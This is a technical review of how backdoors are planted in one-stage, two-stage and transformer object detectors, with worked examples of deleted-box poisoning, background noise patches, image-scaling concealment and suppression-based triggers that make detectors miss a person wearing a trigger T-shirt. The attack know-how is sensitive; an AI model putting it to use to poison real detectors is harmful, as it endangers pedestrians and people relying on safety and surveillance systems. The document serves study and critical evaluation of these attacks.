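# Backdoor susceptibility of one-stage, two-stage and transformer object detectors

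## How object detectors work and how a backdoor gets into one

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "traffic sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and robots depend on detectors to locate the things around them. A detector learns from example photographs on which people have drawn and labelled the correct boxes. An attacker who tampers with these examples, or with the training itself, can give the detector a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger, appears in the image. For example, a detector with a backdoor might find pedestrians about as well as any other detector but miss a pedestrian wearing a particular T-shirt.

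Early work on backdoors studied image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of backdoors in object detectors, which are harder to reason about. One image can contain several objects, most detectors make thousands of overlapping predictions about them, and a rule matches predictions to objects during training. One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors make predictions differently and use different matching rules, so there is some reason to expect that they do not all learn a backdoor equally easily.

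### One street image, three kinds of detector

Suppose a photograph shows a street with a parked car, a bicycle and a person in a blue T-shirt. The person's bounding box is 80 pixels wide and 200 high. Detectors of all three families first pass the photograph through a backbone, a network that turns the image into one or more feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing a patch of the image. The stride is the distance in image pixels between neighboring positions.

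A one-stage detector predicts classes and boxes directly at every position in the image. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) uses three grids of different resolutions, with three anchors (preset reference boxes) in each cell. For each anchor, the network outputs four numbers that shift and resize it into a predicted box, an objectness score for whether the box contains an object, and a score for each class. A 320 by 320 pixel image has grids of 10, 20 and 40 cells a side, which produce 6,300 boxes, most of them over background such as road, sky and walls.

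FCOS and CenterNet, both from 2019, don't use anchor boxes. According to the review *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), such detectors were developed because anchor boxes are complex to design. At each position, FCOS (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2019) predicts a score for each class and the distances to the left, top, right and bottom edges of the object around it. A position on the chest of the T-shirt should give a high score for "person", a short distance up to the top of the head and a long one down to the feet. FCOS makes these predictions on five feature maps with strides from 8 to 128 pixels, which gives 17,064 positions for an image of 800 by 1,024 pixels.

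CenterNet, the detector introduced in *Objects as Points* (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, 2019), represents a person as a single point. It computes a heatmap for each class, with one value for every four-by-four block of pixels. A peak in the "person" heatmap marks the centre of a person, and the network predicts the width and height of the box from the features at that peak.

Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain objects, then classify them. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a region proposal network (RPN) slides a small window over the feature map and, at each position, scores nine anchors (three sizes in three shapes) as object or background. At this stage, the person, the car and the bicycle all count as objects. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. The RPN adjusts the boxes, drops those that largely overlap a higher-scoring one, and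 passes on the highest-scoring of the rest, typically 300 at test time. A classification head then uses the features inside each proposed region to choose a class or background, and adjusts the box again.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer detector that uses neither anchors nor proposals. Its backbone produces a feature map with a stride of 32 pixels. An encoder then uses self-attention to update the features at every position with information from all the others, so the features at the person's position can also reflect the car at the far edge of the picture. A decoder takes in a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, which *MDETR* (2021), a later system built on DETR, describes as slots to be filled with detected objects. Each query gathers information from the encoded image, exchanges information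 with the other queries, and outputs either one box with a class or "no object". The number of queries caps the number of objects the detector can report. Images in COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, contain seven objects on average, so most queries normally output "no object". Several of the attack experiments use DINO, a newer detector in the same family.

### Which predictions count as the person

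The street photograph's annotation has one box for the person, but many predictions may overlap that person. Training therefore needs a rule, called label assignment, that determines which predictions the loss compares with the person's box and which count as background.

Faster R-CNN labels anchors for training by their intersection over union (IoU) with annotated boxes, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Ren and colleagues label an anchor as object if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors in between are left out of the loss. The best-fitting anchor for each annotated box counts as object even if its IoU is below 0.7, so that every object has at least one anchor. For the person in the T-shirt, the tall anchor of the smallest size measures about 91 by 181 pixels. When its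 centre coincides with the person's, its IoU is 0.81 and it counts as object. At the next position, 16 pixels to the side, the IoU drops to 0.63 and the anchor is ignored. The wide anchor of the same area, centred on the same person, has an IoU of 0.29 and counts as background.

YOLOv3 has a narrower rule. Only the best-fitting anchor answers for an object. The loss ignores other anchors whose IoU exceeds 0.5, and it pushes all the rest towards a low objectness score without touching their class scores. (The name YOLO covers many later versions, and they do not all share this rule.)

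FCOS labels points by position rather than overlap. In the 2019 version, every point inside the person's box counts as "person" if its distances to the edges suit the scale of its feature map. In the journal version of *FCOS*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2020) narrowed this to a central area extending 1.5 strides from the middle of the box in each direction. That area holds about nine positions on any one map, and points outside it are background. CenterNet keeps only one positive point per object.

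DETR pairs predictions with objects one to one. Carion and colleagues pad the list of annotated objects with "no object" entries until it is as long as the list of predictions, and then look for the pairing with the lowest total cost. For an object of class $c$ with box $b$, the cost of pairing it with prediction $j$ is

$$-\hat{p}_j(c) + L_{\text{box}}(b, \hat{b}_j)$$

where $\hat{p}_j(c)$ is the probability that prediction $j$ gives to the class and $L_{\text{box}}$ measures the error of its box $\hat{b}_j$. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing efficiently. Suppose one query outputs "person" with probability 0.7 and a box error of 0.2, and another outputs "person" with probability 0.8 and a box error of 0.6. Their costs are −0.5 and −0.2. The pairing gives the person to the first query, and training pushes the second towards "no object", although its answer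 was partly right too.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection*, compared FCOS with RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that uses anchors. With one anchor per position and the minor improvements that FCOS already had, RetinaNet scored 37.0 on COCO in mean average precision (mAP, the usual accuracy score for detectors), against 37.8 for FCOS. RetinaNet also reached 37.8 when it used FCOS's assignment rule, and FCOS fell to 36.9 when it used RetinaNet's IoU rule. Whether the box prediction started from an anchor or a point made no noticeable difference. The gaps are small and the images were clean, so the experiment is not direct evidence about backdoors. It suggests, however, that when two detectors react differently to the same poisoned data, the assignment rule is a more likely reason than the presence of anchors alone.

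### Losses and duplicate boxes

Once every prediction has a label, the loss measures how wrong it is. With differences of detail, all three families use a loss of the form

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{cls}}}\sum_i L_{\text{cls}}(p_i, c_i) + \frac{\lambda}{N_{\text{box}}}\sum_{i:\, c_i \neq \text{background}} L_{\text{box}}(b_i, b_i^{*})$$

Here $p_i$ stands for the scores of prediction $i$, $c_i$ for its assigned label, $b_i$ for its box and $b_i^{*}$ for the annotated box. The two $N$s scale the sums, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For the box term, Faster R-CNN penalises errors in the offsets from the anchor, the 2020 version of FCOS uses an IoU-based measure, and DETR combines coordinate errors with an IoU-based measure. The second sum leaves out background predictions, so their loss depends only on their scores and not on where their boxes are.

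Background predictions vastly outnumber the rest, so most detectors limit their effect on the loss. The RPN of Faster R-CNN trains on a random sample of 256 anchors per image, up to half of them positive. DETR divides the weight of the "no object" term by ten. FCOS and CenterNet use focal loss, which reduces the contribution of predictions that are already nearly right. CenterNet multiplies the loss at a background point by the square of the point's score, so a point with a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.01 and a point with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81. It also reduces the background loss near true centres. Its target heatmap has a smooth peak around each centre, and a point halfway up the peak gets a sixteenth of the normal background weight.

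A trained Faster R-CNN or FCOS tends to output several good boxes for the same person, because training assigned several predictions to each object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates after prediction. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the next box that remains. Zhang and colleagues ran it separately for each class, with an IoU threshold of 0.6. CenterNet uses a simpler test, keeping only heatmap points that score at least as high as their eight neighbours. DETR needs no such step. Its matching encourages exactly one prediction per object, and according to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), the self-attention among the queries can learn to remove duplicates.

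### Training on a deleted box

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the training of a backdoored detector as one minimisation over clean and poisoned images together:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L(f_{\theta}(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poisoned}}} L(f_{\theta}(T(x)), \eta(y))$$

The detector $f_{\theta}$ has parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its annotations. The function $T$ adds the trigger to the image, and $\eta$ changes the annotations to what the attacker wants the detector to output. $L$ is the ordinary detection loss in both sums. The first sum keeps the detector accurate on ordinary images, which hides the backdoor, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. If only the trigger reliably separates the two sets of images, the network can keep both sums low by making its output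 depend on the trigger.

In the street photograph, the blue T-shirt is the trigger. It is already in the image, so $T$ adds nothing. The attacker only deletes the person's box from the annotations. The car and the bicycle keep their boxes, and so do people in other clothes in all the other photographs. Chan and colleagues delete boxes in the same way, but they use software to paste a trigger onto objects of a chosen class, then remove those objects' boxes.

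With the person's box deleted, the predictions that would have matched it are generally labelled "background" instead. Detector designs differ in how many predictions this affects, where they arise (at the points of a feature map, in the RPN, in the classification head or at a single query), and how much weight the loss gives these few relative to all the predictions that were already background. If the attacker had kept the box but changed its label from "person" to "bicycle", assignment by position or overlap would have stayed the same, and those predictions would have learned the new class instead of background.

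### What the attacker controls

The formula does not specify who trains the detector. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only images or annotations. Chan and colleagues assume this kind of attack. The attacker releases a poisoned dataset on the Internet, and a victim trains on it normally, using a loss and procedure that the attacker cannot change.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls training. Their attack adds a loss term that penalises any confident prediction of the true class on an object with the trigger. They justify the assumption by arguing that companies often outsource training or run it on cloud infrastructure. This is plausible, but it gives the attacker more power than poisoning the dataset alone, so a high success rate in this setting is not evidence that dataset poisoning would work as well.

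An attacker can also publish a finished model with the backdoor already in its weights. Liu and colleagues point out that developers commonly download pretrained detectors and fine-tune them (train them further on their own data). The attacker may have had full control over the original training, but the backdoor then has to survive fine-tuning that the attacker doesn't control.

### Attack goals and how to measure them

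A disappearance attack, called cloaking when the target is a person, makes the detector miss an object that bears the trigger. A misclassification attack makes the detector give the object a class the attacker chose. Chan and colleagues distinguish a regional form, in which the trigger affects the object it sits on, from a global form, in which one trigger in a corner of the image changes the class of every object in view. They also describe a generation attack, which produces a box where there is no object, such as a "person" on an empty motorway that makes a self-driving car brake. Some attacks work on any object, while others are limited to one class.

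Three measures recur in the experiments. For a disappearance attack, Dunnett and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer finds under their correct class. For a misclassification attack, the ASR is the share that the detector labels as the attacker's class. A detection counts if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Studies that use video may count frames instead of objects. The true detection rate (TDR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class. A disappearance ASR needs a baseline because every detector misses some objects even without a trigger. If a clean detector misses 15 people in 100, an ASR of 15% may mean that the trigger has no effect.

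The third measure, mAP, is the mean of average precision over all classes. To compute average precision for a class, one ranks all predicted boxes by score and goes down the list, noting at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the resulting curve. On clean images, mAP is a sensible way to check whether a backdoor has damaged normal performance. Some studies also compute it on triggered images, against the original annotations, and treat a low value as proof that objects have vanished.

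A hypothetical test shows why that inference fails. It uses ten photographs, each with one person in the trigger T-shirt. Detector A puts a correct box on each of the ten people with a score of 0.6, but it also outputs four stray "person" boxes per photograph with a score of 0.9. The forty stray boxes rank first, so precision never rises above 10 in 50 and average precision is 20%. Detector B outputs a correct box for two of the people and nothing for the other eight. Its precision is perfect, but its recall stops at 2 in 10, so its average precision is also about 20%. The disappearance ASR is 0% for detector A and 80% for detector B.

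Dunnett and colleagues found a real case close to detector A when they tested an earlier disappearance attack, the Untargeted Backdoor Attack, which shrinks the annotated boxes to zero width and height instead of deleting them. On FCOS, the mAP on triggered images was 4.89 out of 100, but the ASR was only 28.65%, so FCOS still found about seven in ten triggered objects. The low mAP came with duplicate detections and phantom boxes near the objects, which Dunnett and colleagues suspect were caused by the zero-sized boxes. Part of the gap between mAP and ASR may also come from the test images, because the mAP test puts a trigger on every object at once, while the ASR test puts it on one object at a time. Even so, the mAP is a poor guide to how many objects disappeared.

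ASR can also mislead in misclassification attacks. Suppose the attacker wants people in the T-shirt to be detected as bicycles. The detector outputs a "bicycle" box for all ten people, but for seven of them it also outputs a correct "person" box in the same place. ASR is 100% and TDR is 70%. If NMS runs separately for each class, both boxes remain, because a "bicycle" box cannot suppress a "person" box. Dunnett and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the misclassification attack of Chan and colleagues on FCOS. ASR was 99.45% and TDR was 75.94%, so at least three quarters of the triggered objects must have carried both labels. In most of these cases, a car that brakes for anything its detector labels as a person would still have braked.

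## One-stage detectors: triggers in grid cells, anchors and points

Deleting one box from an annotation changes the training target of only a few predictions in a one-stage detector. YOLOv3, for example, makes 10,647 predictions on an input of 416 by 416 pixels, using three anchors per cell in grids of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side. Suppose the street photograph has this size and its annotation still contains the 80 by 200 pixel box of the person in the blue T-shirt. Of the nine anchor shapes that Redmon and Farhadi chose for COCO, the one measuring 156 by 198 pixels fits the person best, with an IoU of 0.51. This anchor belongs to the coarsest grid, and in the cell that contains the middle of the person, training pushes it towards a high objectness score, a high "person" score and the right box. If the person is exactly in the middle of that cell, the same anchor in the cells to the left and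 right is still wide enough to cover the person and also reaches an IoU of 0.51, but the loss ignores those two predictions.

When the attacker deletes the person's box, all three anchors become background, with a target objectness of 0. The other 10,644 predictions keep the labels they had. Three predictions may sound negligible, but background predictions do not all weigh the same. Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Attacking by Aligning*, give the background part of the classical YOLO loss as

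$$L_{\text{noobj}} = \lambda_{\text{noobj}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} (C_{ij} - 0)^2$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the objectness score of anchor $j$ in cell $i$ and the sum runs over all anchors that answer for no object. An anchor over empty road with a score of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the sum. An anchor that has found the person with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81, about 2,000 times as much. (YOLOv3 uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the square, but that also grows with the score.) The loss leaves the class scores of background anchors alone, so the network only has to lower the objectness. That is enough to remove the box, because YOLOv3 multiplies the two.

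FCOS has no such separate score for anchors. In its 2020 version, about nine positions in the middle of the person switch from "person" to background, and the loss lowers their "person" score directly.

In CenterNet, removing a person's box changes the target for the "person" heatmap. An input of 512 by 512 pixels gives a heatmap of 128 by 128 points, and the box marks one of these 16,384 points as the person's centre. The target also has a smooth peak around the centre, which removes most of the background loss at neighbouring points. Without the box, the target is flat. The centre becomes background and its neighbours take the full background loss, so a point that was halfway up the peak now counts sixteen times as much as before. Since focal loss also gives high-scoring background points the most weight, it most heavily penalises the peak that a normally trained network would produce on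 the person.

All of these losses sum over every position in the image, so the positions on the person contribute on every training pass, or 100 times in 100 passes. The RPN of Faster R-CNN, by contrast, samples anchors at random on each pass and can leave out the ones on the person.

Because people in other clothes keep their bounding boxes, the network can reduce this loss most easily by lowering the score only where the features contain the blue T-shirt.

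### A real T-shirt in nineteen videos

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) carried out this attack with a real blue T-shirt that had a cartoon bear on it and cost about $3.50 online. They filmed three volunteers, cut the videos into frames and drew a box around every person except the one in the blue shirt. This gave 502 poisoned frames, and they added 50 more taken in poor light or from further away. The clean data were 14,041 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 object classes. Ma and colleagues put the poisoned share at about 3%, although their counts come to 3.8% with the 50 extra frames. For the one-stage detectors, they changed only the data, not the training procedure.

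The paper reports training YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet. Two detectors are called CenterNet. The paper cites the one that predicts a box's corners as well as its centre, but the backbone and input size it describes fit the simpler one better. Both use a heatmap of centres.

The main test consisted of 17 videos, each between 6 and 22 seconds long. None of the people who wore the trigger shirt in them had appeared in the training frames. Two further videos showed a crowded room in poor light, where the bystanders did not know about the experiment. Ma and colleagues count a frame as a success if the detector outputs no box that overlaps the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. One of the 17 videos was a control without a visible logo, and the other 18 gave these success rates:

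| Scene | Distance (m) | YOLOv3 (%) | YOLOv4 (%) | CenterNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, 3 videos | 1–2 | 90.50 | 94.74 | 100 |
| Corridor, partly backlit, 1 video | 0–5 | 98.11 | 100 | 91.37 |
| Camera circling a standing person, 1 video | 0–1 | 100 | 99.76 | 100 |
| Open ground in sunshine, 5 videos | 0–7 | 99.29 | 99.39 | 98.37 |
| Car park entrance, dark to bright, 3 videos | 0–8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
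| Sports ground with over ten people, 3 videos | 1–10 | 100 | 99.11 | 100 |
| Crowded room, 2 videos | under 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Averaged over the 16 main videos with a visible trigger, the ASR was about 98% for YOLOv3 and 99% for both YOLOv4 and CenterNet, but only 14% for Faster R-CNN on the same frames. Accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed: mAP went from 86.19 to 86.14 for YOLOv3, from 85.15 to 86.29 for YOLOv4, and from 76.50 to 76.53 for CenterNet. Average precision for the "person" class, where one would first look for damage, changed by less than one point in all three, so tests on ordinary images would have given a buyer no reason to suspect any of them.

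The two YOLO versions had their lowest rates in the indoor videos, although the wearer was never more than two metres away. The light there was poor, and in two of the three videos the wearer also turned, once by about 150 degrees and once in a full circle. Because several conditions changed at once, the videos do not show how much each one matters. Training YOLOv3 without the 50 harder frames lowered its average ASR from 97.88% to 85.88%. Including those frames raised the rate from 58.17% to 100% in one of the sports ground videos, with people up to ten metres away, and from 70.37% to 100% in one of the car park videos. In three other videos it was 100% either way. Distance and bad light seem to weaken the backdoor mainly when the poisoned data do not include them, and a few dozen examples seem to restore most of the lost ASR.

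The success rates need to be compared with controls, because a detector that missed people in any unusual clothes would also produce high rates. In the control video, people walked down into the car park with their backs to the camera, so the blue shirt was visible without the bear. The detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames, or 0.75%. This also suggests that the distance and light at the car park entrance cannot explain the 100% rates there.

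The detectors still found people wearing shirts of the same design in other colours. These included black and yellow, which had appeared in the poisoned frames with boxes around the wearers, and colours that were absent from training. Ma and colleagues show still frames from CenterNet in which five students take turns wearing the blue shirt, and whichever student wears it goes undetected.

Ma and colleagues got a less clean result with blue shirts that had other pictures on them. They bought three and filmed a short video of each, and the wearer disappeared in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. They attribute the 14.5% to a gap in the training data, which had boxed examples of the bear on other colours but none of other pictures on this blue. This explanation is reasonable, because the training images did not require the network to learn exactly which picture belonged to the trigger, so a sufficiently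 similar one could partly activate the backdoor.

The headline rates are less solid than 11,400 frames might suggest. At 60 frames per second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to 19 short scenes with one shirt design than to thousands of separate tests. Ma and colleagues also write that the detectors found the wearer again whenever the bear turned out of view, and they give the full-circle video as an example, yet CenterNet has an ASR of 100% on that video. Presumably they left out the frames without a visible bear, in which case the figure does not measure how much of the turn the person stayed hidden.

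Even with these reservations, the effect is far stronger than that of printed adversarial patches, which are designed to fool a detector that nobody has tampered with. In *Dangerous Cloak*, the first version of the study, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) list earlier patch attacks on YOLOv2 with success rates between 17% and 64%, though on different test images. They also expected cloaking to be harder than misclassification, because a detector proposes many boxes for each object and the attacker has to suppress them all. In a one-stage detector, deleting the person's annotated box achieves much of this suppression at once, because every position on the person becomes background.

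### Poisoned images with correct annotations

A careful inspector could catch Ma and colleagues' attack by noticing a person without a bounding box. Two other methods avoid this risk by leaving every visible object correctly annotated.

Cheng and colleagues paste small patches of random noise onto parts of the training images that contain no annotated object, such as road or sky, using five patches per image in the main experiment. They leave the annotations unchanged, and every anchor over a patch already had an objectness target of 0, so the attack adds no wrong labels. Because the patch appears repeatedly at positions labelled background, the network learns to treat it as evidence that no object is present. At test time, Cheng and colleagues paste the same patch onto the middle of an object of any class and check whether its box disappears.

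They used the 118,000 training images of COCO. With patches in 10% of them, the disappearance ASR was 93.5% on YOLOv3 and 85.9% on YOLOv8. The same patch made clean versions of these detectors miss only 6.6% and 2.5% of objects, so occlusion alone does not explain the result. Clean mAP fell by less than one point. YOLOv8 has neither anchors nor a separate objectness score, so the loss must have lowered its class scores directly. This suggests that the attack does not depend on the objectness score that YOLOv3 uses to mark background. For Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector DETR, Cheng and colleagues put patches in every training image, but the ASR reached only 77.0% and 50.7%. The different poisoning rates rule out an exact comparison, but the attack was less successful on these two detectors even though more of their training images were patched.

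Heat maps of the objectness scores in YOLOv3 support the explanation. When the patch is on an object, the scores over that object stay high in a clean network but drop sharply in the poisoned one. The ASR was also high after a single pass through the training data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the network easily learns to group the patch with background because the patch, like walls, water and sky, has a simple texture.

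The same reasoning applies in reverse to a generation attack. Cheng and colleagues put the patch in the middle of annotated hair dryers, which appear in only 0.16% of the training images. Those positions have a high target score, and the poisoned YOLOv3 detected a hair dryer at 99.1% of the patches pasted onto empty background.

The disappearance attack needs a lot of poisoned data, though. In YOLOv3, the ASR was 92.6% with 5% of the images poisoned, or about 5,900 photographs, but 43.9% with 1%. A likely reason is that the training images never show the trigger on a person. Attacks that delete a person's box train the network to treat exactly that case as background. Here, the network is trained on triggers on grass and people without triggers, so it has to generalize from grass to people and treat a person with a trigger as background, even though the head, arms and legs still indicate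 a person.

This indirect learning may also explain why the attack is sensitive to size. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested with patches of a fixed size. When Dunnett and colleagues tested FCOS with patches that scaled with the object, as a real sticker would when seen from different distances, only about a third of the triggered objects disappeared. Cheng and colleagues also tested their poisoned detector on a different set of photographs, taken from cars, and reached 97.5%, but the trigger was again a patch added by software.

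*TransCAB* (2023), by much the same team as the T-shirt study, hides a deleted-box example inside a correctly annotated photograph. Detectors usually work with images of a fixed size, so software shrinks large photographs before training. Common linear resizing calculates each pixel of the small image from at most four pixels of the large one. If the large image is five times as wide and high, most of its pixels don't affect the result. An attacker can slightly change the pixels that do, so that the small image shows something else. An inspector who opens the large photograph sees a street and a bicycle with a correct box around it, but the detector receives an image in which a person in the blue T-shirt stands next to the bicycle without a box.

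Little poisoned data is enough because the detector trains on the same kind of example as in the T-shirt study. With 20 poisoned images out of 14,041 (0.14%), the average ASR over 16 real videos was about 92% on YOLOv4, and the same 20 images gave 86% on YOLOv3. The choice of images had a large effect at this poisoning rate. One random set of 20 gave 94% on YOLOv4 and another only 59%. The weaker set contained more people seen from behind, with the bear out of view.

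CenterNet resisted this small number of poisoned images better than the YOLO versions did. Twenty images that gave 95% on YOLOv4 at the larger input size gave only 36% on CenterNet. With 28 images, CenterNet reached between 74% and 84%, depending on how the attackers chose them, and with 70 it reached 98%. CenterNet therefore needed more poisoned images, but the gap shrank quickly as they were added. The gap may have little to do with CenterNet's use of heatmaps. In the T-shirt study, the YOLO versions started from weights already trained for detection, while CenterNet started from a backbone trained only for classification. If the *TransCAB* experiments used the same starting points, which is plausible because the code came from the same source, CenterNet had more to learn from the same images.

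The network apparently learns to confine the backdoor to the trigger object from the correct boxes around bystanders in the normal attack. To test whether the visible and hidden pictures had to match, the attackers hid the T-shirt scenes in unrelated photographs. The boxes then matched nothing in the hidden scenes, which in effect left everything in them unlabelled. YOLOv4 still missed the wearer about as often, but in frames with the trigger it also missed other people and, in most cases, objects such as bicycles.

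*TransCAB* also includes a misclassification attack, in which the detector should label a person in the shirt as a dining table. The order of the detectors reverses in this version. With 20 poisoned images, Faster R-CNN reached about 93%. YOLOv4 and CenterNet needed more images, and CenterNet stayed below 80% even with 70. *TransCAB* attributes this to the balance of training examples. One-stage detectors learn from many background positions and few object positions, which helps an attacker who wants a person to be treated as background. An attacker who wants to change the class keeps the box, so the detector can learn the new class only from the few positions assigned to the object, which in the YOLOv3 example above is a single anchor. Faster R-CNN trains on a more even mixture of object and background examples.

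This fits the results, but the study did not test it by changing the balance within one detector and measuring the ASR. Nor are one-stage detectors generally safe from misclassification, since the attack of Chan and colleagues reached an ASR above 99% on FCOS with pasted triggers. The reversal is best read as a difference in how many poisoned images each goal requires.

The method's practical weakness is that the attacker has to know the input size and resizing rule the victim will use. Only a few settings are common, so the attacker could prepare images for several of them, but an unusual input size defeats the attack. Resizing each photograph to a random intermediate size first also defeats it, because this scrambles the hidden picture. The deleted-box frames of Ma and colleagues don't have this weakness, but anyone who checks the annotations can find the missing boxes.

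### Triggers that act through suppression

In all the disappearance attacks described so far, the network stops producing a confident box. A box can also disappear later, during NMS. Suppose a person stands in front of a van. The person's box is 80 pixels wide and 200 high, the van's is 120 by 160, and they overlap in an area of 80 by 160. Their IoU is 12,800 divided by 22,400, or 0.57. If the person has a score of 0.9 and the van 0.8, an NMS step that compares boxes of all classes with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the person and deletes the van. If the van's score rises to 0.95 while the person's box and score stay the same, NMS keeps the van and deletes the person.

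*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) offers a possible reason why misclassification triggers fail outdoors. A backdoored detector may produce two boxes for the same object, one with the true class and one with the attacker's. When distance or blur disturbs the trigger, the true box keeps the higher score and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the attacker's box. The paper proposes training with triggers of many sizes and with simulated physical noise, so that the attacker's box gets the higher score more reliably.

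*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this competition between scores as the backdoor. The trigger is an overlap between two ordinary objects, such as a person in front of a sheep or a pedestrian next to a car, and needs no special pattern. The attack adds a term to the training loss that enforces an order of scores, with the trigger object highest, then the victim object, then the attacker's false label. A disappearance attack has no false label, so the car only has to score higher than the pedestrian when the two overlap, as the van did in the example.

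For misclassification, the attackers also annotate a second box, labelled "dog", that largely overlaps the sheep. On an ordinary photograph the "sheep" box scores higher and NMS deletes the "dog" box, so the detector looks normal. When a person stands in front of the sheep, NMS can delete the "sheep" box because it overlaps the person's box. The "dog" box lies off to one side and survives if it overlaps the person's box too little for NMS to delete it. A mislocalisation attack works the same way with a displaced second "sheep" box. Since all this depends on the extra loss term, the attacker must control training, which is a stronger assumption than Ma and colleagues or Cheng and colleagues make.

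In the supplement to *Phantom*, the disappearance ASR for YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv11 and YOLOv12 was between 81.5% and 87.7% on COCO and between 94.8% and 96.9% on PASCAL VOC, and clean mAP stayed within one point of the original. Small differences between the versions are probably not meaningful, because every ASR listed for COCO matches a whole number of successes out of 65. The test set may therefore have contained only about 65 cases, and a three-point gap would be a difference of two objects. Huo and colleagues also show the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians, and state that it is highly sensitive to the size and position of the trigger object. *CIS-BA* (2025) also uses interactions between objects as its trigger, and its ASR was above 98% in six real-world videos with a single trigger and above 95% in three videos with several triggers.

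It is less certain how much of the effect in *Phantom* comes from NMS. Many detectors run NMS separately for each class, so a "car" box cannot delete a "person" box, whatever their scores. Huo and colleagues describe the attack as still effective under several other NMS variants, including one that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, but they give no rates for these. The extra loss term could also teach the network to give the victim a low score when the objects overlap, before NMS runs. Counting the victim's boxes before and after NMS would separate the two explanations.

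The best evidence that NMS plays a real role is Huo and colleagues' report that the attack does not currently work on detectors without it, such as DETR. Elsewhere in the supplement they mention success on a transformer-based detector, but they may mean YOLOv12, which uses attention but belongs to the YOLO family. They do not list YOLOv10, a version designed to run without NMS. CenterNet would be another informative test, because it compares each heatmap point only with its eight neighbours in the same class, so a peak for "car" cannot remove a peak for "person".

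Removing NMS would block at most this one route. A detector trained on photographs with the T-shirt wearer's box deleted gives the wearer a lower score before NMS runs.

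## Two-stage detectors: triggers in region proposals and the classification head

Faster R-CNN reports a box around a person only if the region passes both the region proposal network (RPN) and the classification head. A trigger on a T-shirt could hide the wearer at either stage. It could make the RPN give every anchor on the wearer a low score, so that no proposal covers them, or it could leave the proposals intact and make the head label them all "background".

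A trigger cannot easily hide its wearer from the RPN, because the RPN ranks proposals instead of applying a fixed score cut-off. It typically passes on the best 300, so in a street scene with three objects, most of them cover background such as road and wall. The wearer still reaches the classification head if at least one proposal covering them outranks the weakest of these. Ren and colleagues showed that the head can depend very little on the ranking. When they ignored the RPN's scores and drew 1,000 regions at random, mAP on PASCAL VOC was 55.8, compared with 56.8 for the 300 best proposals. It fell to 44.6 only when they cut the random draw to 100 regions.

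A misclassification attack only needs to affect the classification head, because changing the label on a person's box doesn't change the training targets of the RPN, which doesn't distinguish classes. This may partly explain why 20 poisoned images were enough for the misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN in *TransCAB*. However, the detector can still predict the old label alongside the new one. When Dunnett and colleagues ran the earlier misclassification attack from *BadDet* on Faster R-CNN, ASR was above 99% but TDR was still 45%. They suggest this is because training matches several proposals to each object, which spreads the loss over all of them and leaves some with the true class.

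A generation attack involves both stages, since the RPN has to propose an empty region and the head has to classify it as, say, a person. It is still easy to learn, because the detector only has to recognise the trigger, whereas in a disappearance attack the trigger has to outweigh the visible head, arms and legs of a real person. Chan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and reached an ASR of 95% on COCO and 98% on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN.

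### The T-shirt attack on Faster R-CNN

Ma and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the poisoned frames that had given an average ASR of 98% or more on the one-stage detectors. Its ASR averaged only 14.26% on the 16 main videos with a visible trigger. Two videos raised that average by reaching 89% and 81%, while the other 14 averaged about 4%.

Both exceptions show people walking up from a dark car park into daylight. A third video of the same entrance, with the same lighting and distances, gave only 5%, and Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference. The T-shirt may have activated a partly learned backdoor in the two videos, or Faster R-CNN may have trouble with those scenes. Running a clean Faster R-CNN on the same footage would distinguish between these explanations.

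Ma and colleagues then gave the attacker control of training and made two changes. The first affects the backbone. Software copies each poisoned frame and covers the T-shirt wearer in the copy with a plain block of colour. An extra loss term, the feature loss, penalises differences between the backbone's features for the frame and the copy. The backbone learns to represent the wearer much like a blank rectangle, so the RPN and the head both lose most of the evidence that a person is there.

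The other change affects the RPN's labels. The attacker keeps the wearer's box in the annotations so that the training code can find the anchors that fit it best and label them as background instead of object. This is meant to ensure that the RPN is trained on as much of the wearer as possible under the label "background".

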